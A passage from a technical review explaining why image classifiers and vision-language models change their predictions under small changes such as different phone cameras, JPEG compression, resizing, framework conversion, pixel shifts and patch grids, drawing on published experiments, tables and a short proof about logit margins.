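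Software adds more differences. A decoder turns a JPEG's stored coefficients back into pixels, and some decoders use a faster approximation of this calculation. Resize routines differ too. The network may also run with less precise numbers than in training, such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Finally, developers often train a network in one framework, such as PyTorch, and then convert it to another that runs on phones, and the conversion can introduce mistakes.

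### Five phones in front of a screen

Cidon and colleagues collected 1,537 images of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and showed them one at a time on a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. Five phones mounted in front of the screen (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and one each from LG, HTC and Motorola) photographed each image from five angles. A single MobileNetV2 with fixed parameters classified all the photos. The researchers checked the labels by hand and accepted near-synonyms, such as "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

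They call an image unstable if at least one phone's picture gets a correct label and at least one other phone's picture gets a clearly wrong one. If $\hat{y}_i(x)$ is the label for phone $i$'s picture of image $x$, and $y$ is the correct label, then over $N$ images

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i(x) = y \text{ and } \hat{y}_j(x) \neq y \text{ for some phones } i, j\right]$$

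An image that gets five different wrong labels counts as stable, because it's hard to say which wrong label is worse. The measure also depends on the number of phones. A sixth phone could make a stable image unstable but never the reverse, so the result for five phones isn't comparable to a flip rate between two versions of a file.

Accuracy was similar on all the phones, between 59% and 64%, so it gave little indication of how much the predictions differed between phones. Predictions also differed between pictures taken at different angles with the same phone, but much less than between pictures from different phones.

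### How the low accuracy affects the result

An accuracy of about 60% is low for bottles and bags. It probably makes the instability larger than it would be for a better classifier, since a network that is often wrong tends to have many near-ties between labels. On most unstable images the network had low confidence, and it was about as confident in the wrong labels as in the correct ones. But on a noticeable group of images it was very confident for one phone and not for another, so near-ties don't explain all of the instability.

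Accuracy also limits how high instability can be. With $k$ phones and an average accuracy of $a$, instability cannot exceed $k(1-a)$, because every unstable image has at least one wrong label. For five phones at 62% accuracy, this bound is 190%, so it has no effect. At 97% accuracy it is 15%, which instability would reach only if no two phones mislabeled the same image.

But low accuracy can also hide instability, because an image misclassified on every phone counts as stable. If average accuracy was 62% and instability 15%, then 26% to 35% of the images were misclassified on all five phones, and of those classified correctly on at least one phone, 20% to 23% were misclassified on another. The 14–17% therefore applies to one small network on pictures that were difficult for it, and is a poor estimate for phone cameras in general.

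Photographing a reproduction instead of a real object may have made the phone experiment's pictures harder to classify. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 images from an existing benchmark and photographed the prints with one camera. With automatic exposure, average accuracy was 54% for small prints, 61% when they zoomed in, and 86% to 88% for larger prints of the same images. The set-up alone can therefore make a large difference, but these results don't show how much accuracy the phone experiment lost, because it used a screen rather than paper.

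### Separating the causes

Cidon and colleagues then varied one stage at a time.

| What differed | What stayed the same | Versions compared | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone that took the picture | Image on the screen, network | 5 | 14–17% |
| File format: JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF | Raw photographs, conversion software | 4 | 9.7% |
| Software standing in for the image signal processor | Raw photographs, PNG format | 2 | 14.1% |
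| The phone that ran the network | Image files, network | 5 | 0.6% |

The format test started from raw photographs, which a phone saves before most of its processing. Accuracy was between 53.9% and 55.2% for all four formats. PNG compresses images without losing any data, but this didn't always help. The network recognized one backpack in the HEIF file but called it a "bonnet" in both the JPEG and the PNG.

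The researchers could not access the full image signal processor on any phone, so they processed the raw photographs with two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. Accuracy was 54.8% with ImageMagick and 50.0% with Photoshop. Instability, the share of photographs classified correctly with only one of the programs, was 14.1%. About 9% were correct only with ImageMagick and about 5% only with Photoshop. Processing can therefore cause as much instability as switching phones, but the difference between two desktop programs may be larger or smaller than the difference between the chips in two phones.

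Five other phones ran the network on identical files, to test whether the processor and operating system affect the results. The Huawei and Xiaomi agreed, as did the Samsung, Pixel and Sony, but the two groups differed slightly. The two groups also decoded the JPEGs differently, and all five phones gave the same labels on PNG files. The small disagreement therefore came from JPEG decoding rather than the processors' arithmetic.

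These percentages don't add up to the total for the five phones and aren't shares of it, because the tests compared different numbers of versions and a photograph with a small margin can be unstable in several tests.

Cidon and colleagues converted raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung with the same software, which bypassed most of the phones' own processing. Instability between the two phones fell by only 11.5% of its previous value. The sensors and lenses, which the study didn't test separately, may account for much of the rest, but the raw files may also have contained some processing already. *SNIC* (2025) concluded that the iPhone smooths uniform areas of its raw images and that apps can't turn this off. Noise in a raw photograph should keep growing as the sensitivity setting goes up, and it did on Sony cameras. On iPhones it leveled off, even though the researchers' app had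 turned off every optional feature that merges exposures.

### Evidence from newer cameras and models

The newest phone in the experiment dates from 2019, and no one seems to have directly replicated it with current phones and models. More recent studies cover parts of the question.

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed 100 simple scenes with one Canon camera at many combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity. Different combinations can give equally bright, nearly identical pictures. For each group of such pictures, they divided the standard deviation of a classifier's accuracy by its mean and called the group inconsistent if the result was above 1. Even the five best of 23 classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups, and some exceeded 20%.

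This measure probably misses some instability. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the pictures in a group, the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is above 1 only when $p$ is less than a half. A group in which the classifier is right nine times out of ten counts as consistent, although its label changed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used one camera, so their results concern its settings and not differences between sensors.

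*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compares two phones on 13 classes of waste. In 11 classes, accuracy differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between the phones. It differed by 9.7 to 27.6 points for mango and potato peel, but one phone had taken all the pictures of the hardest objects in those classes. This is some reassurance about accuracy, but individual labels could still differ between phones, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in the accuracy figure.

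Cameras can also affect image search. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* tested whether models could match a smartphone picture of an object with a picture of the same object from another type of camera, or the reverse. A model that was nearly perfect at this could fall below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested deepfake detectors, which are meant to separate real photographs from AI-generated ones, on a million smartphone photographs. False alarms depended on the phone's processing and the detector's training data, not on the scene's brightness. The most heavily processed photographs came from phones of 2018 to 2020, so the newest phones remain largely untested here too.

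### When preprocessing differs from training

A network can also get different pixels after deployment because the product uses different software from that used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) measures the resulting loss of accuracy. The researchers trained more than 20 networks with one set of software and tested them with other decoders, resize routines, color conversions and number formats. Here are the accuracy losses on ImageNet for five of the networks, in percentage points, with figures for the worst resize routine in parentheses.

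| Network | Accuracy with matching software | Other decoders | Other resize routines | Color conversion | 8-bit integers | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, for tiny devices | 63.4% | 0.4 | 4.0 (9.3) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.1% | 1.4 | 1.5 (2.4) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 1.0 | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Swin-Base, a transformer | 83.5% | 0.1 | 0.2 (1.3) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
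| ViT-Base, a transformer | 84.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 (0.7) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Within a family, larger networks generally lost less accuracy. The transformers lost more than the others from color conversion, which happens when a hardware decoder stores color at lower resolution than brightness. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers caused almost no loss. Hardware makers also differ on whether a layer in ResNet-50 that shrinks the image should round its output size up or down. The wrong choice lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, more than the average change of decoder or resize routine but less than the worst resize routine.

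Testing each change separately can underestimate its effect. Switching ResNet-50 to 8-bit integers lowered its accuracy by 0.06 points alone but by 1.09 points when added to the other changes. As in the previous section, the share of predicted labels that changed is at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

The researchers also trained several copies of ResNet-50 with different resize routines and tested each copy with every routine. Nearest-neighbor resizing copies single pixels from the original image instead of averaging several.

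| Trained with | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest-neighbor | Tested with OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbor | 74.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8% | 75.3% | 76.7% |

Most of the 4.4-point accuracy drop with nearest-neighbor resizing in the first row comes from the mismatch between the resizing used in training and in testing, rather than from the cruder method. The copy trained on nearest-neighbor images does better on them than on Pillow's smoother ones. The choice of library also matters. For the copy trained with Pillow, accuracy differs by more than a point between "bilinear" in Pillow and "bilinear" in OpenCV.

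### Converting a network to other software

The largest discrepancies in this area come from converting a network from one software framework to another. In *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2022) ran four networks on 5,500 ImageNet images and compared the top labels before and after conversion. When they converted ResNet101 from PyTorch to TensorFlow Lite, a framework for phones, by way of two intermediate formats, 37% of the labels changed.

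A correct conversion should change the network's calculations only by tiny rounding differences, so a change this large points to a fault. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same team, traces a 37% discrepancy in this conversion to a mismatch between input sizes of 224 and 299 pixels. The paper also lists the conversion at 72.3%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The team's repair tool eliminated all label differences in 12 of 15 faulty conversions.

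The 2022 study also reports a 57% discrepancy between a converted MobileNetV2 and the official TensorFlow Lite version. The two networks were released separately, so some disagreement is normal. But two networks that are each right about 72% of the time can disagree on at most about 56% of images, so the conversion had probably also damaged the network.

Failures are common when a model is converted from one framework to another. Of the 36 conversions covered in *DeltaNN* (2023), 11 crashed and 15 changed labels, in the worst case on every image. Smaller discrepancies can be faults too. In *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), converting InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite changed 240 of 5,500 labels, or 4.4%. The converter had slightly altered some of the network's parameters, and repairing them removed all the differences.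 A developer could easily mistake a 4.4% discrepancy for ordinary variation.

A compiler translates a network into code for a particular chip and may rearrange the calculations to make them faster. Louloudakis and colleagues compared three levels of compiler optimization, the highest of which permits shortcuts that break the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic, and found that the level did not change any label. *DeltaNN* reports the same result for compiler settings and for the type of graphics processor. These findings, and the identical labels for PNG files on five phones, suggest that ordinary differences in arithmetic rarely change these networks' labels. If a large share of labels changes, different input pixels or a faulty conversion are more likely causes.

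### One benchmark score, one pipeline

ResNet-50's benchmark score of 76.4% depends on the decoder and resize routine used in testing as well as on the network. Mismatched software in deployment can cancel the benefit of a larger network. With all the changes in *SysNoise* combined, ResNet-50 falls to 72.4%, below the 73.6% that the smaller ResNet-34 scores with matching software. EfficientNet-B4 similarly falls below the smaller B3, even though B4 needs more than twice as much computation.

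*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* introduces ImageNet-S, a benchmark that provides ImageNet as processed by three decoders and six resize routines. It stores the resulting pixel values instead of JPEGs, so everyone who uses a given version tests on the same input. This makes comparisons between networks fairer, but a product still decodes and resizes images with its own software. To find out how a product will behave, developers need to run photographs from the intended phones through the product's own decoder, resize routine and converted network. Whenever one of these changes, they should compare the individual labels on the same files before and after, as well as the overall accuracy.

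## Why does a change that people barely notice alter the prediction?

A prediction flips when a change to the image shifts the logits enough for another class to overtake the top class. Explaining the flip therefore requires knowing how large the top class's lead was and why a nearly invisible change can move the logits so far.

### How far the logits must move

Kalita and Singh prove a limit that holds for any classifier and any change to the image. Let $\gamma$ be the margin on the clean image and $\Delta$ the logit displacement. The length of the displacement, $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the label flips, then

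$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

To prove it, call the original top class $a$ and the class that replaces it $b$.

1. Before the change, $a$ leads $b$ by at least the margin, because the margin is the lead over the closest rival: $z_a - z_b \ge \gamma$.
2. After the change, $b$ has caught up, so it must have gained at least that much on $a$: $\Delta_b - \Delta_a \ge z_a - z_b \ge \gamma$.
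3. Since $2(\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2) - (\Delta_b - \Delta_a)^2 = (\Delta_a + \Delta_b)^2$, which cannot be negative, $\Delta_b - \Delta_a \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2}$. The other entries of $\Delta$ can only add to its length, so the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$.

Suppose an image gets logits of 4.0 for "cat" and 3.4 for "dog", and recompression changes them to 3.6 and 3.7. The displacement is (−0.4, +0.3), and its length is $\sqrt{0.16 + 0.09} = 0.5$. The label flips even though the original margin was 0.6, because the cat logit fell while the dog logit rose, which changed the margin by 0.7. By the inequality, a displacement of length 0.5 can overcome a margin of up to 0.71.

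A barely noticeable change doesn't have to alter the prediction. A displacement of (+0.4, +0.3) has the same length but raises the margin from 0.6 to 0.7. With 1,000 classes, much of the displacement may also be in the scores of labels that were never close to the top. The inequality can therefore rule out a flip but can't show that one will happen. Kalita and Singh also use it to build a statistical guarantee, which a later section covers.

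In the experiments, mild image changes moved the logits about as far for clear-cut predictions as for close ones. How far they moved was almost unrelated to the margin (a rank correlation of −0.02 for convolutional networks), so most of the predictions that flipped had small margins.

Converting a network to 8-bit integers also changes the logits, although the image stays the same. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that for ResNet-50, if you pick one image whose prediction flipped and one whose prediction didn't at random, the flipped one has the smaller margin 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the conversion. For DeiT, a vision transformer, 84% of the flips under one converter were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins. The pattern broke down for conversions that flipped a large share of predictions, because these flipped confident ones too. Both studies show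 a correlation, since neither altered the margins to see whether the flips would follow, but the inequality makes a coincidence unlikely.

### Subsampling in convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so shifting the image by one pixel should shift the layer's output by one pixel. Many networks end by averaging over all positions, and the average doesn't depend on where things are. Azulay and Weiss prove that a network with only such layers would give the same output for an object and a shifted copy of it.

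Real networks also shrink their internal maps by keeping only every second value, which saves computation. With this step, called subsampling, the argument no longer holds. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with only eight numbers. The first step is max-pooling, which replaces each value with the larger of itself and the next one. The signal is treated as a ring, so the first value follows the last.

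| Step | Original signal | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of each value and the next | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.0 |

After the second step, the two signals are still shifted copies of each other and both average 0.75, but after subsampling, one average is twice the other. Every later layer then works with different numbers, even though the input moved by only one position.

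This is aliasing, which can also happen when photographs are resized. Dropping values avoids aliasing only if at least two of the remaining samples fall within each cycle of the finest pattern, according to the sampling theorem of signal processing. The signal in the table changes too quickly to meet this condition.

A shift by two positions would have left the average unchanged, because subsampling would have kept the same values. Each further subsampling step doubles the shift for which this holds. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 map, a factor of 32, so its design gives exact stability only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in both directions, or one in 1,024 possible shifts. Zhang compared the internal maps of the VGG network before and after shifting the image. The maps moved exactly with the image until the first subsampling step, and matched its movement less closely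 after each later one.

Blurring a map before subsampling removes the fine patterns, but it doesn't always solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single spike:

| Step | Spike in fourth place | Spike in third place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
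| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

Both signals still sum to 8 after subsampling, but the final threshold changes the sums to 0 and 6. Networks apply a similar threshold after almost every layer, and it can create fine patterns like those the blur removed. This helps explain why anti-aliased networks, which blur before subsampling, are steadier but not perfectly stable.

The best evidence that subsampling causes flips comes from an experiment that removed it. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but shifts never changed the predictions of the network without subsampling, even for pictures of a size it had never seen in training. The experiment used 32-pixel images because larger ones require a great deal of computation.

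In classifiers trained on the intermediate layers of larger networks, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predicted labels for the earliest layers and more for deeper ones. This correlation is weaker evidence for the role of subsampling, because deeper layers also differ in many other ways.

A shift can change a prediction even without aliasing. Shifman and Weiss tested the AFC network because its design prevents cyclic shifts from changing its predictions, but a random one-pixel shift of the crop still changed 1.0% of its predicted labels. The new pixels at the border must account for these changes, because they are the only difference between the two kinds of shift.

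### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers subsample heavily in the first step, when they cut the image into patches, and rarely afterward. Each patch, often 16 by 16 pixels, becomes a list of numbers called a token. With patches of two values, the signal from Zhang's example becomes (0,0) (1,1) (0,0) (1,1). Shifting the signal by one value gives (0,1) (1,0) (0,1) (1,0), which has no patch in common with the original.

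The effect is milder in a photograph, where a one-pixel sideways shift makes each 16-pixel patch lose one column of pixels and gain another. A shift of exactly 16 pixels would keep the patches intact and move each one over by one position. But most transformers add a position code to each patch's token, so the same patch produces different numbers in its new position.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, identify further causes in later layers. Attention, which combines information from different patches, responds differently when the content of the patches changes. So does the usual normalization, which rescales each token separately. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023), however, treats normalization as harmless. The disagreement is probably about which shifts matter, since rescaling each token separately is harmless when whole patches change places but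 not when a shift changes their content.

Michaeli and Soudry tested their explanation on XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers. They kept its unusual form of attention, whose output already shifts with the image, and changed or removed the parts that lack this property, including the patch step, the position codes and the normalization. They trained the original and modified versions on ImageNet and applied random cyclic shifts to the images.

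| Model | Accuracy | Labels changed, whole-pixel shifts | Labels changed, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, original | 70.4% | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| XCiT-Nano, modified | 70.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| XCiT-Small, original | 82.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| XCiT-Small, modified | 81.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The network's design therefore caused nearly all of these flips. The experiment doesn't show which component matters most, because the versions with a single component replaced were tested only for accuracy. It also provides less evidence about plain transformers, which have no convolutional layers and use ordinary attention.

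The position of the patch grid also affects the prediction by itself. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) took a transformer that labels every pixel of a street scene, ran it with the grid in four positions, and averaged the results. The score for overlap with the correct regions rose from 52.9 to 53.5, while averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.2. The gain is small, and the task was labeling pixels rather than classifying whole images.

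Transformers don't necessarily flip more often in practice, because a network can learn much of its stability from data even if its design doesn't guarantee it. DINOv2, a transformer, changed fewer labels than ResNet-50 under one-pixel shifts. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reports that shifts of up to 16 pixels lowered the accuracy of transformers no more than that of convolutional networks, although flips that cancel out don't change accuracy. In Michaeli and Soudry's comparison, a plain transformer did worst when the researchers chose the most harmful crop within a few pixels, but it did better than several hybrids under shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

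### Photographer bias

During training, a network usually sees many random crops of each photograph, which should teach it to ignore position. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns this only for pictures like those in the training set. Training reduces mistakes on those pictures but doesn't require stable predictions on others.

Those pictures are not a fair sample of how objects can appear, because people tend to put the object of interest near the center. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) traces this habit, known as photographer bias, to research on human vision. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" photographs and found that almost all the pictures were centered close-ups of the face. A network can classify these correctly without learning to recognize a small terrier in a corner.

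The link described earlier between typical pictures and stable predictions is a correlation, and unusual pictures may simply be harder to classify. The higher flip rate for smaller embedded pictures is stronger evidence, because Azulay and Weiss changed the size themselves. They also trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 pictures that they had randomly shrunk and moved around on a black background, or enlarged and cropped. Each kind of training made predictions steadier mainly for pictures altered in the same way, as their explanation predicts.

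In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the bias across ImageNet. In most classes the object is strongly centered, and on average it fills about half of the image. The researchers then cut objects out of the photographs, used software to fill the holes, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, either in the center or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from another photograph. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.1% of the original photographs correctly.

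| Size of object in a 224-pixel image | Center, own background | Corner, own background | Center, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 84 × 84 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 56 × 56 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Moving an object to the corner lowers accuracy by at most about 6 points, far less than shrinking it does. The background matters even more for small objects, so the network must often be relying on the surroundings. Some of the loss occurs because a smaller object has less detail and a pasted rectangle looks artificial, rather than because of bias. The experiment measures accuracy after large changes rather than flips after small ones, but it suggests why unusual framing could make flips more likely. If the network gets less evidence from the object itself, the correct label's lead over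 the other labels is probably smaller.

A small margin may not be the whole reason. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence on a picture also predicted how stable other networks would be on it, but apparently less well than the picture's similarity to the training set did. Similarity may therefore affect how far the logits move as well as the initial margin.

### Object size in training and in use

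The same object also tends to look larger during training than afterward, even when the photographs are of the same kind. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) traces this to standard preprocessing. In training, software cuts out a random region covering 8% to 100% of the photograph's area and resizes it to 224 pixels. In testing, it uses the 256-pixel resize and central crop described earlier.

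If the training region's side is a fraction $\sigma$ of the photograph's side, then for a square photograph

$$\frac{\text{object size in testing}}{\text{object size in training}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

The fraction $\sigma$ ranges from 0.28 to 1 and averages about 0.71, so the ratio averages about 0.80. An object can appear only a third as large in testing as it did in a training crop.

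Resizing an image can change the prediction because nothing in a convolutional network's design makes its output independent of size. Touvron and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops and tested it on larger and smaller crops that showed the same part of the photograph.

| Size of test crop | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 29.4% |
| 128 pixels | 65.4% |
| 224 pixels (as in training) | 77.0% |
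| 256 pixels | 78.0% |
| 288 pixels | 78.4% |
| 320 pixels | 78.3% |
| 384 pixels | 77.7% |
| 448 pixels | 76.6% |

Accuracy was highest at 288 pixels, 1.29 times the training size. Enlarging objects by a factor of 1.25 would cancel the average mismatch, so the peak is close to what we would expect if the explanation is right. Larger crops also contain more detail, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

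Changing the crop size also changes the distribution of values that reach the last layer. ResNet-50 averages its final map over all positions before computing the logits. That map has 49 positions for a 224-pixel crop but only 4 for a 64-pixel one, and an average of 4 values varies more. From the larger crop to the smaller, the share of averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. The last layer had not learned to work with this distribution. When Touvron and colleagues briefly retrained the last layers at the new size, the averages returned close to their original distribution.

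Products that always feed the network 224-pixel crops avoid this second effect but not the first. Resizing to 232 pixels instead of 256, as the newer ResNet-50 parameters require, makes every object about 9% smaller. These experiments changed only the size of the input, so they are good evidence that size affects accuracy, but they didn't count flips. A mismatch in object size is at most an indirect cause of flips. It can present objects at sizes the network classifies less accurately, and a further small change may then be more likely to flip the prediction.

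### Traces of compression and resizing

Shifting or resizing a picture changes where its content falls on the pixel grid. JPEG compression leaves the content in place, so its effect needs a different explanation. Networks may respond to how a picture was processed as well as to what it shows.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested this in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, the source of the image-search results described earlier. They used 47 existing visual encoders, networks that turn pictures into embeddings, without changing them. Some had been trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, some (such as DINOv2) on unlabeled pictures, and some (such as CLIP) on pictures with captions. The researchers processed each picture in one of several ways, then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the processing method from the embedding.

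| Processing | Versions | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced color resolution | 17% |
| Sharpening | None or one of two strengths | 33% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double the width and height | 33% |
| Interpolation (the resizing method) | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos or box | 25% |

With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier correctly identified compression, sharpening and resizing on ImageNet more than 80% of the time. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the classifier still did well above chance with the best encoders. Encoders trained without labels generally retained the least information about processing. Encoders can thus retain information about differences that most people would never see, such as between JPEG quality 85 and 95.

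Ramos and colleagues checked whether these traces also affect what the network recognizes, using the test described earlier, in which each picture gets the label of the most similar training pictures. In one example with a heavily affected caption-trained encoder, 4 of the 10 most similar pictures had the correct label when all the pictures had the same processing. That number rose to 8 when only the pictures with the correct label shared the test picture's processing, and fell to 2 when only the pictures with wrong labels did.

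These arrangements are extreme. Accuracy was usually only slightly lower when all the training pictures had one kind of processing and the test picture had another than when the processing matched, and a random mix gave a similar result. A mismatch alone thus does little harm on average. The traces matter most when processing is correlated with the label, such as when most pictures of one product come from a website that compresses heavily. The experiment altered the processing directly, so it is good evidence that the traces can change a label in this kind of search. Ordinary classifiers use a trained final layer instead, and it is unknown how many of their prediction changes under JPEG compression come from such traces.

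It is also only partly clear why some encoders retain more of this information. Training without labels usually uses heavily altered copies of each picture, which rewards encoders for ignoring color and sharpness. In a supplementary experiment, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without random color changes, grayscale and blur. Training with these alterations greatly weakened the traces of processing and their effect on labels. But SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, retains less information about JPEG compression even though its training didn't include heavy alterations. The researchers conclude that they can't pinpoint the cause.

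### Flips that remain unexplained

Small margins don't explain why confident predictions sometimes flip. If the top label has probability $p$, the second can have at most $1-p$, so the margin is at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At 99% confidence, the margin is at least 4.6. By the flip inequality, flipping the prediction then takes a displacement of length at least 3.2, more than six times the length in the cat and dog example.

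Such movements do happen. Shifman and Weiss show a photograph of a golf ball for which the probability DINOv2 assigns to the correct label changes drastically when the crop moves by a few pixels, even though the ball stays in full view. In the five-phone experiment, too, the network was sometimes very confident on one phone's picture and not on another's. The inequality implies that the logits moved a long way in any confident flip, but it doesn't explain why they did so for that picture and not for a similar one. Similarity to the training photographs predicts how often a group of pictures will flip, but not which ones.

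Explanations based on an object's position or size don't cover faint noise, which changes neither. Kalita and Singh don't explain why the same amount of noise flipped far more predictions on retinal scans than on photographs. Fine detail alone seems unlikely to explain the flips in every model. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found flip rates of about 50% whether the added noise contained fine patterns, coarse ones or both. The margins also shrank steadily as the noise grew stronger, even for answers that did not flip.

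It's also unclear how much each cause contributes. Azulay and Weiss come closest to separating two of them, aliasing and unusual framing. Anti-aliased networks were stable on typical photographs, but a one-pixel shift still changed up to 20% of their labels on the least typical ones. Blurring before subsampling doesn't remove all aliasing, so we can't tell how many of the remaining changes come from unusual framing.

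## Do models that answer questions about images change their answers too?

Yes, they change their answers about as often as classifiers do. Moving a picture by a few pixels changed 4% to 8% of the answers in tests of seven vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. These figures are harder to interpret than those for classifiers because a vision-language model can also give different answers to the same picture.

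### From picture to answer

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe the three parts of such a model. A vision encoder computes an embedding for each patch of the image. A small network called a projector converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then reads the converted embeddings and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

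In their system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. Nearly all of the model therefore works from the encoder's output rather than from pixels. The language model may dampen a small difference in the patches, or it may amplify it. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

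### What counts as a changed answer

"A dog" and "It's a dog" are the same answer, so a comparison of raw text would count too many flips. Most tests avoid this with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Some let the model write freely and then extract its choice. Others, including *Same Answer, Different Representations*, skip the writing and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For picture $x$, question $q$ and option $o$, the score is

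$$s(o \mid x) = \log P(o \mid x, q)$$

The option with the highest score is taken as the answer, and the margin is again its lead over the second-highest. This method removes randomness but may misrepresent what the model would have written. Scored this way, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL was right on 65.7% of questions, and the 32-billion-parameter version on 44.1%. The larger version is unlikely to be that much worse at interpreting images, so the scoring method probably explains part of the gap.

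A model normally picks each token of its answer at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. Developers can set the "temperature" to 0 so that it always takes the most likely token, but this doesn't always make a commercial model repeatable. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same settings on the same home videos. Accuracy averaged 73.0%, and the best and worst runs were 7 percentage points apart.

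A test of such a model therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs on the same picture. Open models are easier to control. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed every source of randomness in two open models, and repeating one complete experiment gave exactly the same 1,040 answers.

### Shifts, crops and resizing

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. It answered yes, but changed its answer to no when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. They then tested seven models on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that have different answers, so that a model can't succeed without using the image. They applied eight cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to each photograph, as well as other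 changes.

| Model | Answers changed per shift | Images with a change in at least one of eight shifts | Answers changed after resizing to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 2% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% |

The last two are commercial models. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only 560 images and did not measure how often their answers change when the same input is repeated, so some of the changes may be random. Answer changes cluster on certain images. Eight shifts affected 17% of the images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but if each shift changed a random 6% of its answers, they would affect about 39%.

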